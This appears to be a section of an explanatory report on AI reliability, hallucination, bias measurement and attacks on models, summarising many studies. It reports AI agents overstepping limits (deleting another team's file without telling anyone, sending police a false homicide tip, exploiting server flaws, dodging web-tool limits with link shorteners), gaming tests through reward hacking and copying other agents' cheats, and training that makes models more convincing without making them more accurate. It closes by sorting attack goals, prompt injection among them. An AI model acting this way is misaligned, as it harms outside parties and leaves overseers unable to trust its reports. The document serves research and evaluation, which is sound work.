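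Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They don't think another specialised hallucination test would help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose instead that the instructions for each question in existing benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer and how confident a model should be before answering. Developers could then no longer gain by training their models to guess when unsure.

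This is a convincing account of the incentives, but there are reasons for doubt about how much it explains:

- The survey of benchmarks shows that guessing pays, not that it is the main reason models guess. To establish that, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compare them. OpenAI's own data show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the theory, but human raters who prefer confident answers could have had the same effect.
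- Developers choose their own training rewards. A company that wanted a more cautious model could penalise wrong answers in post-training today and accept a lower place on the leaderboards. The benchmarks explain why this is commercially unattractive, but they don't prevent it.
- The theory needs a clear line between true and false. As *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out, an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala had no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The 2025 version allows any set of plausible statements to count as errors, which solves that problem, but it still treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous dose as equally bad.

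Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although some writers have concluded from results like these that it is. They point out that the bounds apply to well-calibrated pre-trained models. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most of what people ask of chatbots.

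### What the error rates measure

The SimpleQA Verified benchmark uses short factual questions to test how reliably a model recalls facts. Bengio and colleagues conclude from its public leaderboard, as of November 2025, that models have become better at this, but that even leading ones still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Because the benchmark tests recall, its results are weak evidence of how well a product that searches the web first will perform. Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, which is the difference that matters most to a user. Two models may each answer 60% of the questions correctly, while one gets the other 40% wrong and the second declines to answer them.

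For medicine, the same report cites a 2023 *Nature* study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. Bengio and colleagues use it to show that passing a medical exam does not make a model safe to consult. The study is better evidence for that point than for the size of today's risk, because its models are several generations old and the report doesn't give the share of harmful answers that doctors would have produced.

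The error rate also depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole documents. Suppose a model writes biographies with 20 factual claims each, and each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a biography has no errors is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, so about a third of the biographies contain at least one. The rate per claim may be enough for someone who needs a rough overview, but a lawyer who has to sign a brief cares whether it contains any errors at all. Courts have already dealt with briefs that cited precedents that did not exist.

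Error rates also differ between languages, which the section on bias takes up.

### How errors add up when a model acts

An agent has to get a series of steps right, so even a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a task has 100 independent steps, the agent has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of getting them all right. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Small gains in accuracy therefore make much longer tasks possible. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents fail more often on longer tasks, but the length of the tasks they can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

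The model is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, agents can correct their own mistakes. When a program an agent wrote crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. If an agent gets 99% of steps right at first and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%. Second, errors cluster. An agent that gets every step wrong on one task in a hundred, and makes no mistakes on the others, also averages 99% per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks rather than 37%.

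But an agent can only repair a mistake that it notices and can undo. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

#### The false murder tip

In July 2026 a similar failure reached the outside world, without any attacker or malicious request. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The page did not describe the killer, but the model submitted a tip that said "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic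 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The message resembles an invented birthday because it looks like a plausible tip, but nothing in the process required it to be true. Anthropic's instructions made matters worse. They told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending forms. No list of prohibitions will cover every case, but a model with good judgement would have recognised a false witness statement as destructive, and this model did not.

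The notification went to the police department's spam folder, and nobody acted on the tip. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm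 that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

#### How common are such actions?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents of a more serious kind, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, and found no other incidents as severe.

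The very low rate of four in 481 million comes from a total that includes a great many transcripts in which the model had no way to reach the internet. In tests by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. An office assistant works under neither set of conditions, so a company cannot use either figure as its expected failure rate.

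The largest collection of evidence on everyday use is also the least certain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43%, while destructive actions make up 17%. By the project's ratings, 79% of the incidents caused no damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be turned into a failure rate because the number of tasks that went well is unknown. They do suggest that users encounter overeager agents more often than agents that deliberately game a test, which account for 6% of the complaints.

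### Differences between models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a fairer comparison because it tests every model on the same tasks. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. This is a reliability failure because the user doesn't get what they asked for. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times and keeps the tasks private.

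| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Faisal reports. Rates also vary widely among Google's models, so a buyer has to check the particular model, not just the company's name. Small gaps are less informative. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in one run in five of a single scenario, and never elsewhere, would score 0.8%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, but not the difference between 1% and 63%.

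A low rate for single agents may not hold for groups. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was limited evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems. Vaid has since provided experimental evidence from 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% copied it when the record showed that it had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

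Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These are experiments rather than observations of deployed systems, but they undermine the assumption that a second agent provides an independent check on the first.

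### What reduces errors, and by how much?

#### Retrieval and tools

Retrieval-augmented generation adds fetched documents to the prompt, so the model no longer has to rely on its training for rare facts, such as a birthday that appeared in the training data once or never. It also helps with events after the end of training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer hallucinations with retrieval.

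Retrieval reduces errors, but a correct answer then depends on the search finding the right document, the document being correct and current, and the model reporting it faithfully. When the search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will still guess. Retrieval doesn't help with reasoning errors such as the miscounted letters. It also exposes the model to text that an attacker may have written, which the section on attacks covers.

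Tools help models most when a program can produce or check the answer. A calculator makes arithmetic dependable, and a coding agent can run its own code to see whether it works. But an agent may also learn to pass the check without doing what the user wanted, and tools that let a model look something up often also let it take actions, such as submitting a form.

#### Training and instructions

Post-training has reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can also increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and then raised it. Training a model to abstain looks more promising, because other research has found signals in models' internal activity that help to predict whether an answer is right. A tester can check the result by setting different confidence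 thresholds and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong at each.

A model that declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 90% will withhold many correct answers, and users may prefer a competitor that always replies. The right threshold depends on the use. A tool that gives drug doses should require more confidence before answering than one for pub quizzes, where guessing is acceptable.

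The easiest safeguard for agents is to tell them what not to do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, although some of those increases may be due to chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each prompt.

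#### Human checking and over-trust

The last safeguard is usually a person who reads the answer or approves the action, but this works badly if the person trusts the model too much. Bengio and colleagues list users' tendency to accept confident-sounding outputs uncritically as one reason AI errors raise concerns that human errors do not. People often treat fluency and precise detail as signs of knowledge, which they often are when a person is speaking. But a language model can produce "30 September" as easily as "some time in autumn", whether or not it has any basis for the date.

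Training can make this worse. In one experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but did not make it more accurate. Developers use human ratings to train models, so the people who are supposed to catch errors may in effect be training models to make those errors harder to notice.

A more accurate model doesn't automatically reduce the number of errors that get past a human reviewer. In an invented example, a model is wrong 10% of the time and an alert reviewer catches nine out of ten errors, so 1% of the answers are wrong and get through. A newer model is wrong only 2% of the time, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only half the errors, so 1% still get through. This is why a deployer should measure the error rate of the person and model together, for instance by planting known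 errors in the reviewer's queue.

Asking models to judge their own conduct is an unreliable way to detect cheating. AISI tested whether models went outside the permitted scope of its cybersecurity tasks or took actions that the rules prohibited. All five models did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked them afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to read the records of each run and flag cheating. Because AISI tuned this monitor to avoid false alarms, it probably missed some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

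### Are models reliable enough for critical uses?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical domains require. Models have improved a good deal since they wrote this, and the best scores on Gray Swan's benchmark are low, but the newer results still support the conclusion for agents with broad freedom to act. If the 0.8% cheating rate carried over to its own work, an organisation that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day would have to expect it to cheat on about 80 of them. Anthropic, which knows its models better than any customer does, decided it could not yet let them use the live internet in its own evaluations.

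The conclusion is weaker for narrow systems. A deployer can restrict a model to questions that a vetted database answers, require it to quote the passage it relies on, and have it refuse everything else. This gives up much of the technology's appeal but removes many opportunities for error. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative, since doctors, lawyers and programmers make mistakes too. The report doesn't define "critical" or set a tolerable failure rate, so readers can test its conclusion only for a particular use with a particular standard.

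Showing that a system rarely fails takes a large test. If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$. At that confidence level, showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that match its real work. A new version of the model would need a new set of trials.

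## How is bias in a model measured, and what has been found?

A model can have a low average error rate and still make far more errors for some groups of users than for others. If nearly all of a tool's users write in English, the tool can fail every Tigrinya speaker and its overall score will hardly change. This unequal performance is one of four things that people call bias.

| Kind | Example | Usual measurement |
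|---|---|---|
| Demeaning or stereotyped content | A story generator makes every nurse a woman and every thief a foreigner | Count the stereotyped answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| Unequal decisions about people | A screening tool rejects a CV that it accepted under another name | Submit the same case twice with one detail changed |
| Worse performance for some languages or dialects | A health chatbot gives sound advice in English and dangerous advice in Hausa | Ask the same questions in each language and compare accuracy |
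| Political slant | A model argues well for one party's tax plan and feebly for the other's | Make matching requests from opposing sides |

All four can start in the training data, which contains stereotypes, has little text in many languages and, in some languages, includes a lot of government news. Post-training can reduce these problems or add new ones, for instance when a developer overcorrects for stereotypes. Deployers also contribute. A recruiter may tell a model to look for people who "fit our culture", and a clinic without reliable internet may install a small model that works poorly in the local language.

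Outsiders usually see only the finished product's answers, so they can't tell which stage caused a difference. To find out, they need versions of the same model from before and after post-training, which open-weight developers sometimes publish.

### The paired test

In a paired test, a researcher gives a model two inputs that differ in only one detail, such as the name on a CV, the dialect of a letter or the religion of a tenant. If the answers differ consistently, that detail is the cause.

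Economists developed the method of comparing responses to CVs under different names to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which two economists sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method works even better on a model, which can judge exactly the same CV under both names, because a human recruiter would notice the repetition.

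Suppose a tester runs 200 CVs through a screening model, first with one set of names and then with another. The model shortlists 120 (60%) the first time and 84 (42%) the second time. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.70$$

Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The model's ratio of 0.70 is below the 0.80 threshold. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing adverse-impact rules, but applicants can still sue.

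The result might have been different with another 200 CVs. To judge how much chance could matter, the tester has to look at what happened to each CV. Suppose the outcomes were these:

| | Shortlisted with the second name | Rejected with the second name |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortlisted with the first name** | 76 | 44 |
| **Rejected with the first name** | 8 | 72 |

The 148 CVs that got the same answer twice say nothing about which names the model prefers. The evidence is in the other 52. If names made no difference, these would split roughly 26 to 26, but here they split 44 to 8. McNemar's test, which Gao and his co-authors use for their own data, turns this into a number:

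$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|44-8|-1)^2}{44+8} \approx 23.6$$

Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the names almost certainly matter. It is less certain that the model falls below the four-fifths threshold (0.8), because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.61 to 0.81. With 2,000 CVs and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.67 to 0.73.

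A ratio of selection rates, like CAISI's ratio for hijacked agents, can mislead when the rates themselves are not given. If 98% of one group and 80% of another are shortlisted, the ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths test, yet applicants in the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected (20% against 2%). Rates of 60% and 42% are also 18 points apart, but their ratio is 0.70, which fails. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the gap was only about 3.2 points, but callbacks were so rare that the ratio was about 0.67.

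### Prejudice that direct questions miss

By 2024 developers had trained their chatbots not to make racist statements, so asking a model directly about a group no longer revealed much. Hofmann and colleagues used dialect instead in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, pairs of texts in African American English and standardised American English, without mentioning race. They then asked the models what the speaker was like, what job would suit the speaker, and how a court should decide the speaker's case.

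The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial, the models convicted these speakers in 69% of cases, compared with 62% for the other speakers. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty 28% of the time, compared with 23% for the other speakers. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' answers were much more positive. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers but not the judgements based on dialect.

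The study is important because it showed that a model can pass an obvious test for bias and fail a subtler one. However, its murder scenario was unrealistic, because no court decides such a case from one sentence of a defendant's speech, and all five models it tested are now old.

Bai, Wang and colleagues confirmed this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) with eight models that developers had trained to avoid open prejudice. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how readily people link a group with a concept. The model gets two names typical of different groups and a list of words, such as terms for science and the humanities, and writes one of the names next to each word. In a second test, it decides between two people, for example who should lead a project and who should take the notes. The researchers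 found stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health in all eight models.

A fair objection to the first task is that a model can't do it without using some association, and having learned a stereotype is not the same as acting on it. The second test partly answers this objection because it requires a decision. But it also forces a choice between two people about whom the model has almost no information, whereas an assistant may be allowed to reply "I can't tell from their names."

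Most such tests use American stereotypes. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit organisation Humane Intelligence therefore ran a red-teaming exercise with 54 specialists in language and culture from nine Asian countries. The specialists tried to get biased answers from four models, in English and in their own languages. About 69% of the successful attempts were in the regional languages. This does not by itself show that the models are more biased in those languages, because the share also depends on how many attempts were made in each language. The exercise was mainly useful for the material it collected, since American tests are unlikely to cover stereotypes about, say, migrants from a particular Indian state.

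### Do models discriminate between job applicants?

Gao and his co-authors ran the largest recent paired test of CV screening. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each of 14 models judged one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. In a second set, they compared male and female names.

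The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Each of the 13 newer models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names. A small Llama model from 2024 had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. Both of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps were too small to distinguish from zero.

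These effects are modest. Even with GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name changed the decision in only 5.8% of pairs. The decision favoured the White candidate in 953 of those pairs and the Black candidate in 443. A gap of 2.12 percentage points breaks the four-fifths rule only if the model accepts fewer than about 11% of White candidates. Still, across 100,000 applications from Black candidates, it would mean roughly 2,100 fewer interviews.

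Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training changed between 2023 and 2024 and first overcorrected the old bias, then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after post-training. They also switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models and accepted only one-word answers, which is not how a careful employer would use the models.

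Tests that use simple prompts may also understate bias. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to a hiring test, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed almost neutral without those details then showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points, all in favour of Black and female candidates.

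A model can also look fair because it performs its task poorly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) audited eight AI platforms, first comparing how they treated different groups and then testing whether they could tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Some platforms that seemed unbiased were mostly matching keywords. Choosing candidates at random would also show no racial bias, so an audit needs to report accuracy alongside the gap between groups.

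*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a study by the recruitment software company Eightfold, used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. With the best general-purpose language model, the lowest selection rate for any group was 0.81 times the highest, just above the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for Eightfold's own product was 0.96, a result in which the company has a commercial interest. Each group was made up of different candidates, so some of the difference in selection rates may reflect their qualifications.

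According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### Which languages do models serve badly?

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few, according to the United Nations panel, and recent studies suggest that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. Lack of text only partly explains the gap, since the panel estimates that developers don't serve more than 1,000 languages that have enough data and digital use for models to include them properly.

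Language affects the safety of a model's outputs as well as their quality. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language.

The panel's most alarming examples are in Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a sentence telling a patient they had received intravenous antibiotics, it turned the antibiotics into insecticide. The examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google Translate on English medical sentences, 500 for Tigrinya and 500 for Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used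 official language. Native speakers rated the clinical risk of each translation, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

Some errors came from missing words. In one case the software dropped a negation and turned an instruction not to put weight on an injured limb into an instruction to do so. Others came from idioms. A plan to "wean down" a medicine was translated into Amharic as a plan to cut off breasts.

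The software repeatedly translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, so these were not one-off errors. But Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to show many kinds of error, including some that came back badly garbled when they translated them into the other language and back into English. Their error rates therefore don't apply to ordinary medical text. Their main experiment also didn't cover chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, although the panel presents its examples under a heading about AI in general.

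The choice of model can matter more than the language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) examined medical answers in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. It compared a leading model with small, compressed models that a clinic can run offline on cheap hardware. Poor performance was associated with the small models rather than with Hausa itself. This suggests that good performance in Hausa is technically possible, but clinics in poor regions are the most likely to depend on small models, and most published evaluations cover large ones.

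### How state media affect a model's answers

Political slant in a model can come from sources other than its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. It compared models' answers to the same political questions in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, the answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than the English answers. The UN panel cites the study as evidence that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. That claim is broader than the finding, because a model may describe Turkmenistan's government more favourably in Turkmen than in English without preferring it to Norway's in either language.

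A correlation between countries could have many causes, so Waight and her co-authors traced the mechanism in China. They compared Chinese web pages in a public training dataset with articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or distributed through a state-backed news app. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of them.

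Next, the researchers further pre-trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages had a smaller effect. Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both languages. Human raters saw each pair of answers in a single language, without labels, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75% of pairs. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

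Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of these steps is conclusive alone. English text may simply be more critical of authoritarian governments, although the pattern across countries held when they used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead. Together, the steps make a strong case that censorship and propaganda reach models through ordinary web data, even if nobody intends it.

The problem persists in newer models. Co-author Messing repeated the main tests on current models and found that local-language answers were more favourable where press freedom was lower, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation measures how consistent this pattern is across countries, not how large the slant is in any one answer. He also found that, of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, which fits CAISI's findings on state narratives.

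### What should count as bias?

NIST's 2024 profile treats harmful bias mainly as prejudice, or worse performance for some groups and languages. The EU's AI Act has a similar focus. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The reasoning is that people can lose a job, a loan or proper medical care because of a characteristic that should not matter. Testers can often measure these harms.

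President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, addresses a different concern, models that distort facts for the sake of a social goal, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as the chief example. The best-known case is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. Google suspended the feature. The order's supporters can reasonably argue that a public servant who asks a factual question needs a true answer, and that the government should not pay for a tool that favours one side in politics.

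The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), its guidance to agencies, sets out two requirements:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
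- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Critics object that the government buying the model has an ideology of its own and would be deciding what counts as ideological. A developer that wants federal contracts may avoid answers that displease the current administration, even accurate ones. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap, because a model can pick up a slant from a foreign government's propaganda in web data without its developer intending it. Only the truth-seeking rule would clearly cover that case, and only where the propaganda is factually wrong.

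A CV screener that prefers one race is unfair under both approaches, but the two can conflict over a request for a picture of "a surgeon". One designer may want the pictures to match the actual share of women among surgeons, another may want an even split to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, and a third may want the model to ask the user. Measurement cannot settle this, because the designers disagree about what the picture is for.

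#### What the US rules now require

Since December 2025, agencies have had to write the two principles into new contracts for language models. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

An agency is required to ask only for an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way to report bad outputs, most of which large developers publish anyway. It may also ask for bias test results and about any changes a supplier made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy European discrimination law might therefore have to explain the change to a US agency.

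The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026) applies the guidance to the department's contracts. The letter introduces a standard contract clause and provides for independent tests with pairs of political prompts. It also defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and requires plans to test for it and reduce it. Suppliers to the department therefore have to deal with both meanings of "bias". The letter does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

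#### How developers test for political slant

Developers have adapted the paired test to politics. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a Republican health policy and the other for one in favour of the Democratic alternative. A grading model checks whether both essays show the same effort, whether they acknowledge the other side's arguments, and whether the tested model refused either request. Anthropic rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Because Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model as the main grader, differences of a few points mean little.

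In October 2025, OpenAI took another approach, writing about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged and included both left-leaning and right-leaning versions. A grader checked the answers for five faults, including expressing personal political opinions, covering only one side and echoing and amplifying the user's anger. The models did well on neutral questions and less well on charged ones, particularly those worded from the left.

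Such tests measure whether a model treats two sides alike, but equal treatment is not always accurate. If one politician says that a vaccine causes autism and another says that it doesn't, an accurate model will not support both claims equally. The two federal principles then conflict, and a supplier that optimises for a symmetry score may make its model less accurate.

### Why removing one bias can create another

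The clearest example is in the CV results, where newer models no longer favor White and male names, but many have a smaller bias in the opposite direction. A developer that trains a model to avoid one kind of error, and tests only for that kind, will not notice if the training overcorrects.

Hiding a characteristic can also increase bias. *Aligned but Blind*, by Sun, Mao and colleagues, compared models before and after training to follow a developer's values. The training improved answers to direct questions about race but increased stereotyped word associations. When a word such as "black" could mean either a colour or a group of people, the trained models were less likely to represent it internally as referring to race, so their safeguards against racism probably didn't activate. The researchers reduced the stereotyping by strengthening the models' representation of race in the early stages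 of processing.

Some conflicts between fairness measures are mathematical. If 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 30 of 100 from another, a perfect screener would accept those 80 people, giving selection rates of 50% and 30%. The ratio between them is 0.60, so the screener would fail the four-fifths test. To accept 40 from each group, it would have to reject 10 qualified applicants from the first and accept 10 unqualified ones from the second. Equal selection rates and equal treatment of equally qualified people are both reasonable aims, but no screener can achieve both when the groups differ in this way. The difference may itself be the result of earlier discrimination, for example in schooling, and assessing CVs more accurately would not correct it.

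Mitigation has considerably reduced bias based on names on CVs, and GPT-5.4-mini had almost no measurable gap in a simple test. In more realistic tests, Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate often failed. They had more success neutralising the patterns in a model's internal activity that represent race and gender, which usually reduced the gaps to below one percentage point. This method requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that pays to use a closed model has to rely on the developer.

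An employer can also remove names before the model sees a CV. This is cheap and worth doing, but mention of a women's football club or a historically Black university, or a turn of phrase, may still reveal the applicant's gender or race.

Progress on languages is harder because the main remedies are more data and better models. Nigatu and colleagues tried rewording the English sentences and translating them through a related language first. Both methods fixed some errors but introduced others, and neither made a poor translation system safe. Purpose-built tools look more promising. The United Nations panel describes an assistant in one country's national health app that reached 93% accuracy in first-line diagnosis, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign product. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a health service may benefit from adapting a model to its own patients and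 testing it on them before use.

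## How well can models be defended against jailbreaks and prompt injection?

A low average error rate gives much less protection against attackers than against accidental errors, such as a translation tool confusing antibiotics with insecticide. Attackers look for failures on purpose and can keep trying until they find one.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on AI systems by what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control and when the attack happens. NIST published this taxonomy in March 2025, and its writers included staff of both the US and UK testing institutes. For generative AI it has four goals:

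| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To stop other people from using the system | Text on a web page sends a research assistant into an endless task |
| Integrity violation | To make the system serve the attacker's ends | A product page makes a shopping assistant recommend a fraudulent seller |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information | A message makes an e-mail assistant forward private letters |
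| Misuse enablement | To get past the owner's restrictions | A user obtains instructions for making a weapon |

The first three goals are familiar from ordinary computer security. Misuse enablement is specific to generative AI, whose owners restrict what their systems may produce.

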